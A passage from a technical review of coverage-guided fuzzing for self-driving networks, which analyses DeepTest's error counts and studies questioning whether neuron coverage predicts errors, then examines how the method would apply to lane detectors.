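| Rotation | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Scaling | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shear | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | 0 | 56 |
| *All simple mutations* | *152* | *129* | *49* | *330* |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| **Total** | **1,092** | **393** | **4,854** | **6,339** |

Fog on Rambo accounts for 4,112 errors, or 65 per cent of the total. Each error is one image, not necessarily a separate fault. Neighbouring frames of a video look alike and the fog filter is the same throughout, so one weakness could cause most of them. Pei and colleagues similarly warn that, with their own method, small changes to one failing image can produce many more with the same root cause.

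Rambo's unusual input, which consists only of differences between frames, may explain part of the result. A patch of road with the value 80 in two frames gives an input of 0. If the tester mixes only the newer frame in equal parts with smoke of value 180, the patch rises to 130 and the difference to 50, as though something had moved. If both frames contain the same smoke, the smoke cancels out, but every real difference between the frames is halved. The tester learns little from either case about how Rambo would handle fog that drifts and thickens with distance.

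The guided search has the highest error rate that can be worked out from the published figures. About 35 per cent of the images it kept for Chauffeur were errors, 29 per cent for Epoch and 77 per cent for Rambo. But without the filter, the network may have been right to change its steering for some of these images.

The counts also depend heavily on λ. The next table keeps ε at 0.03 for the simple mutations.

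| λ | Simple mutations | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 89 | 287 | 3,732 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 | 3,464 |

Raising λ from 1 to 5 removes nearly 99 per cent of the errors from simple mutations, and raising it to 10 leaves only three. Most of these errors were therefore close to the limit, and the tester's choice of λ largely determines whether they count as errors. The number of errors also depends on ε. At λ = 5, simple mutations cause 95 errors with ε = 0.01 and 641 with ε = 0.05.

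Doubling λ from 5 to 10 reduces the counts for fog and the guided search much less, by 37 and 27 per cent respectively, so many of these outputs were far from the human driver's angle. These are also the results for which DeepTest checked least carefully that the human's angle was still correct.

### Errors rejected by hand

Tian and colleagues inspected the reported errors and judged 130 of them, or 2 per cent, to be false positives, meaning that the network's output was safe. The false-positive rate varies a good deal, however.

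| Mutation | Reported errors | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mutations | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |

The thousands of fog errors keep the overall rate low. For Rambo in rain, 11 of the 27 reported errors were false positives.

All the researchers reviewed the images and agreed on the false positives, though they call such an inspection subjective and approximate. They had also built the tool they were assessing, and they had to judge from a still picture whether an angle was safe. They do not report a similar inspection of images that passed, so the number of errors DeepTest missed is unknown.

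### Retraining Epoch

Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to images from one Udacity recording to see whether mutated images could improve a network. They retrained Epoch on a random 66 per cent of these images together with the original training data, then tested it on the remaining 34 per cent and on the unaltered versions.

| Test images | Error before retraining | Error after retraining | Reduction |
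|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| With fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| With rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

Epoch learned to cope with this fog and rain without performing worse on clear images. However, the random split probably put many near-identical frames in both the training and test sets, so Epoch may have learned features of that recording as well as how to handle the weather. After retraining, it did better on the rainy images than on the clear ones, which would be strange if it had only learned to ignore rain. A fair control would have added unaltered images from the same recording to the training data, and a harder test would have used fog and rain on a different road.

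The experiment also does not show a benefit from coverage, because Tian and colleagues picked the retraining images at random, without checking which neurons they activated.

Epoch's error in fog was 0.18, which is 0.08 above its error on clear images. A filter with ε = 0.03 would therefore have rejected this fog and all 135 errors that DeepTest reported for Epoch in it. The filter would have hidden a real weakness if the fog is realistic, but those errors should not count if the fog makes the road unreadable.

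### What the relation misses

A rule that only compares a network's answers on the seed and the mutant cannot detect an error the network makes equally on both. For example, if a network steers 10 degrees too little on a certain bend in both sunshine and fog, its two answers agree. DeepTest compares the network's angle on the mutant with the human's angle, so it could detect this error, but only if its limit is below 10 degrees. With a limit of 13.7 degrees the network passes, while with a limit of 3.4 degrees DeepTest reports the error but wrongly attributes it to the fog.

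The human's steering angle is also only what one driver did at that moment. At a junction, turning and going straight may both be correct, and the image may not show which the driver intended.

The relation works worst for mutations that should change the steering. If a tester shifts a road picture 50 pixels to the right, the lane appears further to the right, and a good network might steer right to return to the lane's centre. DeepTest would count a large enough correction as an error, but would pass a network that did not respond to the shift.

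Even a network that always outputs zero satisfies the strictest version of the metamorphic relation on every image, because its outputs for the seed and the mutant are identical. Its average error is also the same for every mutation, so every simple mutation passes DeepTest's filter. DeepTest would report errors only where the human steered sharply, and it would report the same errors for every mutation.

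Training experiments suggest that the assumption of an unchanged angle holds only for small shifts. Oinar and Kim altered their training images to make their models more robust. The models learned well with shifts of 5 to 10 pixels, but with horizontal shifts of 30 to 60 pixels and vertical shifts of 25, they tended to output a value near zero for every frame. One likely reason is that the recorded angles no longer fitted the shifted roads, so the models could do little better than predict a middle value. Nine of DeepTest's ten shift settings exceed 10 pixels, though its images may not be the same size as Oinar and Kim's.

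A metamorphic relation can also require the output to change. Epoch's developers used mirrored images in training, according to Oinar and Kim, and a tester could require the opposite steering angle for such images. This rule has exceptions, because mirroring also moves the car to the other side of the road, where different steering may be correct for a network trained on right-hand traffic.

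## Does higher coverage mean better testing?

Neuron coverage can guide a fuzzer well only if images that activate new neurons are more likely to expose errors than other altered images. Guo and colleagues describe this as the underlying assumption of coverage-guided testing. They also list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

Altered images may expose errors, and retraining on them may make a network more robust, even if coverage contributes nothing. Neither result is therefore evidence that higher coverage means better testing. A fuzzer that applied fog and blur and kept images at random would probably still find many errors. To show that coverage helps, testers have to compare images that raise it with images that do not.

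### Coverage and steering angle in DeepTest

Tian and colleagues began their evaluation of DeepTest by testing whether neuron coverage changes with a network's output. They measured coverage and the predicted steering angle for each road image, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if images with higher coverage always have larger angles, −1 if they always have smaller ones, and close to 0 if angles tend neither to rise nor to fall as coverage increases.

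| Network | Whole network | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | −0.10 | Convolutional part 0.28, LSTM −0.10 |
| Rambo | −0.11 | −0.19, 0.10 and −0.11 |
| Epoch | 0.78 | – |

All these correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a very weak correlation can be significant. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 1 per cent for Chauffeur and Rambo and 61 per cent for Epoch.

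Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage is a reasonable measure of the diversity of a set of inputs and outputs, and can therefore help find unusual cases. But they correlated coverage with the network's output, not with its error. Suppose a network activates 40 neurons on straight roads and 80 on bends, and steers correctly on both. Coverage would correlate strongly with steering angle even though there were no errors to find. If another network failed mainly on faded lane lines, and those activated fewer neurons than fresh ones, its errors would occur at low coverage.

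The Epoch result is also hard to interpret. Positive steering angles are left turns, so a correlation of 0.78 would normally mean that Epoch activates more neurons when it steers left. Yet the same table in the DeepTest paper reports higher coverage for right turns. The two results would be consistent if the correlation used the size of the angle regardless of direction, but DeepTest does not say that it did.

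The Udacity recordings include the human driver's steering angle for every unaltered image, so Tian and colleagues could have checked directly whether the network's angle was further from the human's on images with higher coverage. DeepTest reports no such comparison. Many of the images kept by the guided search broke DeepTest's steering rule, but the team did not run the same search without coverage for comparison.

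### Comparisons of coverage with faults

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption that higher coverage means better testing. They generated 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks. Six networks classified digits or everyday objects, and the other two were DAVE-2 steering networks that Pei and colleagues had used, with road images from Udacity. Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 neurons in each steering network, while Pei and colleagues count 1,560, apparently because Harel-Canada and colleagues count every entry in a feature map as a neuron.

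They altered the images with two adversarial attacks, which use gradients to calculate a small pixel change that makes a network answer wrongly. To raise coverage, they added a term to each attack. In one case, the program looks for the pixel change that minimises

size of the change + a × attack term + b × Σ imbalance of a layer, summed over all layers

The attack term falls as the network's answer gets worse. A layer's imbalance is high if a few of its neurons are very active and the others are not. Reducing the imbalance pulls all the neurons' activations towards the layer's average, which lifts inactive neurons over the threshold. A larger b gives more weight to reducing the imbalance.

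The researchers then checked how a test set's coverage correlated with the share of attacks that succeeded, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible outputs. They measured naturalness with two standard scores that estimate how closely generated images resemble real ones. They measured the spread with Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology that is 1 if every answer is equally common and falls towards 0 as one answer dominates. If a cat-or-dog classifier labels 90 per cent of the images as cats, for example, the evenness is 0.47.

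| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 results | 33 | 29 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 | 19 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 | 40 |

The naturalness result plausibly applies to road images too. An ordinary road image activates only a small share of Epoch's neurons, so an image that activates most of them is unlikely to look like an ordinary photograph. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes the images towards those classes and makes the spread of answers less even.

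The negative correlation with successful attacks is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. When the pixel change is limited, adding any second goal to an attack will often make it worse at its first. A fuzzer like DeepTest doesn't have quite the same conflict, because it picks mutations without aiming for errors and uses coverage only to decide which images to keep. The headline counts also combine the two steering networks with classifiers. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn against making it the goal of test generation, and add that research on ordinary software has raised similar doubts about whether code coverage predicts how many defects a test set finds.

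Early tools that used coverage found many errors, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, attribute this mainly to the tools' search for errors rather than to coverage. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into a huge number of small regions. Even if each of DAVE-2's 1,560 neurons could only be on or off, there would be more than 10^469 combinations, and the 5,614 Udacity test images could occupy at most 5,614 of them. Li, Ma and colleagues found that natural images are very sparse in this space, while adversarial examples occur throughout it. A program searching for errors will therefore find them almost anywhere and will usually reach new regions as it does so, which makes coverage and the number of errors rise together without one causing the other.

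This explanation fits DeepXplore well, because its search optimizes directly for disagreement and might find almost as many errors without the coverage term. It fits DeepTest less well, because DeepTest does not choose its mutations to cause errors.

Evidence from language models supports the explanation. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren and colleagues compared inputs that caused errors with noisy inputs that did not cause errors. The erroneous inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the noisy ones. They infer that erroneous inputs raise coverage largely because they are new to the network. If the same is true of road images, a coverage-guided fuzzer will collect unfamiliar images, most of which the network may handle correctly.

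*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) describes a study in which Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with robustness in 100 classifiers of digits and everyday objects. One of their measures of robustness was the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, changing the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.3. Networks with high coverage were not necessarily robust, and retraining that raised a network's coverage did not necessarily make it more robust. The coverage criteria correlated with one another, which may help to explain why FuzzInsight found similar retraining gains whichever criterion guided the search.

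*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2022) replicated an earlier critical study on four image-classification datasets and confirmed its conclusion that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones, such as adversarial attacks. This comparison does not isolate the value of coverage guidance, because the two kinds of method also alter images in different ways. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many of the coverage criteria it evaluated are insensitive to a test set's diversity and its ability to detect defects.

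Of these critical studies, only the one by Harel-Canada and colleagues includes networks that steer cars. The others give good reason to doubt that higher coverage means better testing, but they do not measure how coverage relates to steering errors in fog or rain.

### What full coverage can miss

A network can still have undiscovered errors after testing reaches 100 per cent neuron coverage. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing for Deep Learning*, observed unusual behaviour in networks after their tests had activated every neuron. They therefore call neuron coverage a coarse and insufficient criterion. Full coverage may also be easy to reach. Pei and colleagues report that the ordinary test set for their malware detectors reached 100 per cent, though it was not designed to activate particular neurons. Their three classifiers for digits reached only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6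 per cent on 10,000 test images.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that high coverage means the tests include many features the network learned in training, which might only show that the test set shares the training set's biases. Suppose a steering network has never seen snow and has no neuron that responds specifically to it. A test set of sunny roads could then activate all its neurons, and the score would not show that snow was missing. Tests of an ordinary program can also cover every line without revealing that the programmer forgot a case, but programmers usually work from a specification that lists the cases, whereas a steering network has only its training images.

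Criteria such as NBC and SNAC, which count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, partly avoid this problem because a snowy road may push some neurons beyond that range. But the tester still has to supply the snowy images.

### Coverage in a person detector

The work by Pavlitskaya and colleagues is closer to road perception than the studies of digits and objects. They tested YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image, on CrowdHuman, a collection of indoor and outdoor pictures of crowds. The pictures were not taken from cars, but a driving system also has to detect people in camera images.

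This task has a more reliable oracle than steering. People have labelled the position of every person in the pictures, and when a mutation moves the picture, the program can move the labels with it. The researchers measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which is high if the detector finds most of the people and few of its boxes are wrong. They counted an altered image as a bug if

mAP for the altered image / mAP for the original ≤ α

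They set α to 0.6 for the milder definition and 0.3 for the stricter one. If the detector scores 50 per cent on the original, a score of 30 per cent or less on the altered version meets the milder definition, and 15 per cent or less meets the stricter one. Unlike DeepTest's rule, this one measures the mutation's effect directly.

The researchers trained a baseline detector on about 10,000 images, used another 5,000 to look for bugs and kept 4,370 for testing. Their mutations changed colours, brightness, contrast and sharpness, mirrored the image, shifted it by up to two pixels, and scaled and cropped it. They ran three rounds with 1,000 images each, then five more in which they mutated the failures again. In a separate series, they used an adversarial attack that makes the detector report many people who are not there.

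Before any retraining, the researchers measured the baseline detector's accuracy and neuron coverage on three versions of the test pictures. One version was corrupted with alterations that others had proposed for testing object detectors in autonomous driving.

| Test pictures | Accuracy | Coverage, threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.45% | 64.81% | 56.44% | 2.55% |
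| Corrupted | 25.32% | 63.66% | 56.10% | 2.49% |
| Adversarial | 28.71% | 69.27% | 57.04% | 3.38% |

The detector does much worse on both kinds of altered pictures, but its coverage falls slightly on the corrupted ones and rises on the adversarial ones. A tester who ranked the three sets by coverage would put the corrupted pictures last, even though they reduce accuracy the most. Corrupted pictures are also more relevant to a self-driving car than adversarial ones, which someone has to construct on purpose.

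To test whether coverage improves the search for bugs, Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran the search with and without requiring an altered image to produce higher coverage than its original. They tried neuron coverage, NBC, SNAC, and the last two together. They then retrained the detector on the bugs from each search. The table gives the average improvement in accuracy over the baseline.

| Bugs used for retraining | Test pictures | With coverage condition | Without |
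|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutations | Original | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| | Corrupted | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| | Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Adversarial attack | Original | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| | Corrupted | 35.93% | 36.38% |
| | Adversarial | 63.50% | 67.19% |

The search found several thousand bugs, and retraining on them helped a lot. For example, retraining on bugs from ordinary mutations, without the coverage condition, raised accuracy on adversarial pictures from 28.71 to about 47 per cent. But adding the condition improved the average in only one of the six comparisons, by 0.36 percentage points.

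These results do not show that coverage does harm. Each average without the condition comes from only two retrained detectors, and for ordinary mutations their gains on adversarial pictures were 58.34 and 68.58 per cent, a gap far larger than any difference in the table. Plain neuron coverage produced the two lowest gains on both corrupted and adversarial pictures among the ten detectors retrained on ordinary mutations, but not among those retrained on adversarial bugs.

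Keeping only bugs that raise coverage tends to leave fewer for retraining when the search covers the same number of pictures. The comparison therefore shows whether discarding the other bugs helps, but not whether a bug that raises coverage is more useful than one that doesn't. Testing that would have required retraining on equal numbers of each.

This guidance also differs slightly from DeepTest's. DeepTest looks for altered images that add to the coverage of all earlier images, but here an altered image only had to exceed the coverage of its own original. Coverage could steer the search only in the later rounds, which started from the bugs that had met that condition. A fuzzer that built up coverage over many generations might do better, although these results give no evidence that it would.

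Part of the retrained detectors' 26 per cent gain on original pictures could have come from training on more unaltered pictures. When the researchers found a bug, they saved the original picture along with the altered one. If both went into retraining, the new detectors also learned from unaltered pictures that the baseline had never seen. A detector retrained on the same number of new pictures, without any mutations, would have provided a fair comparison.

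### The case for coverage

The best evidence for coverage concerns particular kinds of fault. TensorFuzz found rare numerical errors that random search missed, and DeepHunter found errors using KMNC in a network where it had found none using plain neuron coverage. These experiments show that a feedback signal can help a search keep making progress, and that the search can stall when the signal saturates. Both experiments used classifiers, and DeepHunter's compared two coverage criteria with each other but not with a search that ignores coverage.

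For steering networks, the most encouraging results come from surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual an image's activations are relative to those from training. In the comparison by Kim, Feldt and Yoo, DeepXplore's images raised a DAVE-2 network's surprise coverage far more than its neuron coverage. DeepXplore searches for images that make networks disagree, so in this case higher surprise coverage came with more suspected errors.

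But DeepXplore's images also had black rectangles or altered lighting, which would be unusual whether or not the network handled them correctly. To separate the effect of unusual images from that of errors, the researchers would have needed equally unusual images on which the network still steered well. Ren and colleagues later made this kind of comparison with language models and found very little extra coverage for errors. Surprise can still help testers check whether a test set goes beyond the training data. It is less suitable for counting faults, especially since Chauffeur's more surprising images also tended to be harder for people to make out.

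NLC, the criterion based on how widely a layer's outputs spread, has the strongest claims among recent measures. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, set out eight requirements for a good criterion and argued that only NLC met them all. They also ranked several test sets by their believed quality, then checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute that ranking in their 2026 review.

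| Ranking by Yuan and colleagues | Their reason | Objection from Kim, Humbatova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary test images above noisy copies of 100 of them | The copies are less diverse | The copies can still vary a great deal from the network's point of view |
| Adversarial images above ordinary ones | They expose more faults | A set of extreme cases can expose faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested |
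| Ordinary images above 1,000 adversarially altered ones that the network still classifies as before | The altered set is smaller and causes no errors | The altered images lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer |

The objection to ranking adversarial images higher applies to much of the research on coverage. A test that crashes a program is valuable even if it runs very little of the code. A good test set also needs ordinary cases as well as extreme ones, so coverage and the number of errors may measure different strengths of a test set. A weak correlation between the two therefore does not prove that coverage is worthless, but it does undermine using coverage to guide a fuzzer, whose purpose is to find errors.

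To support their case, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they created 101 networks with planted faults and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46, which contradicts the ranking, but only by two networks. The team also appears to have altered the whole test set, while Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 images and gave the smaller size as one reason for ranking the altered set lower.

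Their criticism of how NLC behaves during a search is more convincing. Suppose two images give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the set still includes the first two images. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by updating the score only when an image raises it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. If the program processes 5 and −5 first, it keeps all four images and ends at 62.5. If it processes 10 and −10 first, it ignores the other two and stays at 100.

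When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the order of real test images 20 times, the lowest NLC score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. A fuzzer using NLC could therefore keep an image in one run and discard it in another, depending on when it reached the image. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total score in every network they examined. If the same were true of a steering network, whose last layer outputs the steering angle, NLC would mostly measure how much that angle varies.

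Yuan and colleagues also compared criteria as guides for mutating images and found NLC the most effective, which is one of the main claims made for it. In their review, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues call this comparison properly designed and do not dispute its results. They recommend judging criteria by whether they lead a test generator to useful failures, or by how well they respond to planted or real faults. They note that research on coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples and that the field still has no comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

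Ren and colleagues found similarly mixed results for language models. Coverage reflected the diversity of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 4.56 per cent more adversarial inputs according to the study's abstract, or 3.35 per cent more according to its introduction. Even the higher figure is a small gain for a method that records a large network's activations at every step. Driving networks might benefit more or less. To find out, a tester would need to compare the guided search with one that doesn't use coverage but has the same time and mutations.

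### Coverage in safety standards

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, recommends measuring code coverage, which records the statements and branches that tests have run. For the most safety-critical software, it also recommends modified condition/decision coverage. A few images could be enough to meet the statement target for a network's code, and the standard has no equivalent target for neurons.

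ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 guide to testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage and related measures. But the guide is a technical report, a type of ISO document that provides information and sets no requirements, so a carmaker that wants to cite neuron coverage as evidence of safety has to justify its own choice of criterion, threshold and target.

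## Applying the method to lane detection

Researchers have tried coverage-guided fuzzing on classifiers, a person detector and steering networks, but a search found no published study that fuzzes a lane detector under neuron coverage. Published tests of lane detectors alter roads in other ways and compare the detected lines with labels. These labels give lane detection an advantage over steering, because people can mark a painted line much more precisely than they can specify the correct steering angle, but most of the rest of the method fits lane detection badly.

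### From pixels to lane lines

The planner computes the car's path from the lane lines on either side, so it needs each line as a separate curve or ordered set of points. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sorts detectors by how the network represents a line.

| Representation | What the network outputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | A probability for every pixel | SCNN |
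| Row positions | The most likely column for the line in each row | UFLD, also called UltraFast |
| Keypoints | Points on the lines, which the program then groups | GANet |
| Line anchors | Sideways offsets from preset straight lines | LaneATT, CLRNet, LaneFormer |
| Curve | The coefficients of a curve | PolyLaneNet, BezierLaneNet |

*Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced SCNN, which produces a probability map for each of four lane lines. A small second network estimates whether each line exists. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the program finds the most probable position in every twentieth row of the map and joins these positions with a smooth curve. A disturbance in the map therefore affects the result only if it moves one of these positions or changes the estimate. In a detector that predicts a curve's coefficients, however, a change to one coefficient can move the whole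 line.

Researchers still test these designs. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used simulated roads to test every design in the table except PolyLaneNet. On unaltered scenes, LaneFormer placed 90 per cent of lane points correctly, and CLRNet and GANet 88 per cent each. SCNN and UFLD, two of the older designs, placed about 70 per cent correctly.

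### How TuSimple and CULane score a detector

TuSimple and CULane are the two standard benchmarks. TuSimple has 6,408 motorway images taken in steady light. CULane has 133,235 frames from drives around Beijing, nearly three quarters of them in difficult conditions such as heavy traffic.

TuSimple compares points. Its labels give the column of each lane line at every tenth row of the image, and

accuracy = (predicted points within 20 pixels of the label) / (labelled points)

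A line counts as found if about 85 per cent of its points are correct. For example, a line with 50 labelled points needs at least 43 correct points.

CULane compares areas. It draws the predicted line and the labelled line 30 pixels wide, then divides the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). If both lines are vertical and the prediction is d pixels too far to one side,

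IoU = (30 − d) / (30 + d)

For a vertical line, an error of 5 pixels gives an IoU of 0.71, and an error of 10 gives exactly 0.5. Pan and colleagues used limits of 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.5 is now the usual choice. Under that limit, a vertical line must be less than 10 pixels off to count as correct. TuSimple allows almost 20, although its images are a different size.

Both benchmarks then combine precision, the share of reported lines that are correct, and recall, the share of labelled lines that the detector found.

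F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector finds three of four labelled lines and reports nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.86. *LanePerf* (2025) describes F1 as the most commonly used measure for lane detection.

A fuzzer could use either score to recognise errors instead of DeepTest's tolerance, which is based on the network's own average error. F1 doesn't change when a line moves by 8 pixels, but it drops sharply once the line crosses the limit. Accuracy changes more gradually because each point counts separately.

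### Averaging hides the position of the line

DeepTest averages each feature map and compares the result with the threshold. The following two maps could come from a kernel that responds to painted lines, applied to one image with the line on the left and another with it on the right.

| Line on the left | Line on the right |
|---|---|
| 0 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 0 |
| 0 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 0 |
| 0 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 0 |

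Each map has 15 entries that add up to 15, so both averages are 1. If the other maps also differ only in position, the two images give identical neuron coverage, and a fuzzer that has kept one will discard the other. KMNC, NBC and SNAC also cannot distinguish the images if they are computed from the same averages. The average would still be 1 if the three fives were in unconnected places, although the detector might then find no line.

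This follows from the definition, but real images would rarely match so exactly. Moving a line also changes the background around it, and in some networks the neurons in later layers depend on position. Losing position information hardly matters for a classifier, because a car has the same label on either side of the picture, but it matters for a lane detector because its task is to locate the lines.

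Harel-Canada and colleagues apparently counted every entry of a feature map as its own neuron. Doing so here would preserve the position of lane lines but make coverage too sensitive to small shifts. SCNN takes images of 800 × 288 pixels, so one map at that resolution has 230,400 entries. Moving a 200-row line by one column could activate 200 new entries. The fuzzer would then fill its queue with slightly shifted copies of the same road image.

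A tester could compromise by averaging the left, middle and right of each map separately. In the example, the two left-hand columns average 2.5 in one map and 0 in the other, so the images would count as different. No one has tested whether images chosen this way reveal more errors.

### Labels that move with the road

Shifting, shearing or rotating a road image moves the lines in it, so the old labels no longer fit. The size of the mismatch depends on the direction of the line. Suppose a line moves m columns to the right for every row further down the image. If the tester shifts the picture s pixels to the right and s pixels down, the line's position at any given height changes by

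s × (1 − m)

| Direction of the line | m | Change after a shift of 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0 | 30 pixels to the right |
| Down and to the right, at 45 degrees | 1 | None |
| Down and to the left, at 45 degrees | −1 | 60 pixels to the right |

The lines of the car's own lane usually spread apart towards the bottom of the picture. If the labels are not moved, TuSimple's 20-pixel rule would therefore accept a perfect detection of the right-hand line in this example but reject a perfect detection of the left-hand one.

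The remedy is to apply the formula that moves the pixels to every label point as well. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did this for the boxes around people, and *TigAug* (2025) does it for traffic lights. Its weather and camera effects should leave the detected lights unchanged, while edits that move a light or change its state should change the output to match.

When an image is shifted, lane labels need more care than bounding boxes. TuSimple's labels sit on fixed rows, so after a vertical shift of 15 pixels the tester has to calculate new points between the old ones. If part of a line leaves the image, the tester must also remove the labels for that part. On the opposite side, the shift leaves an empty strip, which image software commonly fills with black. The edge of that strip is long, straight and high in contrast, so a detector may report it as a lane line.

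Rotation can produce a line that some detectors cannot represent. If a line rises at 30 degrees and the tester rotates the image 30 degrees the other way, the line becomes horizontal. A row-based detector gives each line one position per row, so it cannot describe a horizontal line, however well it detects the paint. This failure has little relevance to driving because a car's camera almost never tilts that far.

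Correct labels in the image do not guarantee correct positions on the road. According to He and colleagues, many systems project the detected lines onto the ground using the camera's known position and angle and assuming the ground is flat. Rotating the image imitates a tilted camera, so if the tester keeps the old camera settings, the software will convert even a perfect detection into the wrong position in metres.

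Mutations of the road itself raise the same issue. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes relations that require the output to stay within a set margin when a mutation changes the background, adds snow or narrows the lane but keeps the lane's direction and angle. This is reasonable for a system that outputs a path, because the middle of a narrower lane can stay where it was, but a lane detector should report that the lines have moved inwards.

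### When fog or blur hides the line

Adding fog or blur to an image does not move the lane line, so the original label still gives its true position, but the line may no longer be visible. A five-pixel averaging blur removes 40 per cent of a narrow line's contrast, and at some strength nothing remains to detect. A rule that requires the same output at every strength will then count as errors failures that no detector could avoid.

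CULane's labels make this harder to judge. Pan and colleagues labelled lines even where vehicles covered them or they had worn away, because they wanted detectors to infer the lines' position from the surroundings. When a lorry covers part of a line, the visible part shows where the rest must be, but thick fog can hide both the line and the surroundings that would help locate it.

The benchmark score also rewards guessing. Suppose fog hides two of four labelled lines.

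| Behaviour | Lines reported | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only the visible lines | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Guesses the other two and gets one right | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The guessing detector scores higher, even though it reports a line that does not exist. If the car can hand control back to the driver, reporting that the line is not visible may be safer. An oracle that compares only the outputs for the seed and the mutant cannot take this into account.

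The labels offer a partial solution. They mark where the line should be, so a program can compare the brightness there with the brightness of the road beside it in the mutated image. If the contrast has fallen from 120 to 5, the tester can set the image aside or accept "no line" as a correct answer. Someone still has to choose the minimum contrast, and brightness is only a rough guide to whether a detector could find the line.

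### Detectors that use several frames

The standard benchmarks favour detectors that process one image at a time, because CULane's images are not consecutive and TuSimple labels only the last frame of each 20-frame clip. Real systems, however, have good reason to use earlier frames. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) notes that the original lane detector in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, is a recurrent network that takes information from the previous frame.

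If a fuzzer adds fog only to the labelled frame of a TuSimple clip, a detector that also uses earlier frames still receives 19 clear ones. It may recover the line from those, in which case the test would understate the effect of fog. DeepTest had a similar problem with Chauffeur, whose LSTM also uses earlier frames.

Applying the mutation to every frame is not enough either, because effects differ in how they change over time. A tilted camera should keep the same angle throughout the clip, while sensor noise should be new in each frame. A stain on the road has to stay in one place on the road, so it must move and grow in the picture. At 72 km/h and 20 frames per second, the car gets one metre closer to it between frames. Drawing the stain correctly requires the camera's geometry and the car's speed, neither of which a fuzzer needs to edit single photographs.

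Work on testing driving models has begun to include image sequences. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to generate metamorphic tests for driving systems and applies them to four single-frame models and two that process several frames. A fuzzer for multi-frame networks would also need a rule for counting coverage, since a neuron may be responding to fog in the current frame or to something from several frames earlier.

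### Shadows, reflections and other false lines

Even with correct labels and consistent frames, the usual mutations miss many situations that confuse lane detectors. They change the whole picture in roughly the same way, for example by brightening or darkening every pixel, so they don't add small features that resemble lane lines. Some of the most misleading features are of this kind, such as the dark stripes that a fence's shadow can put on the road, or the bright ones that sunlight through a railing can make.

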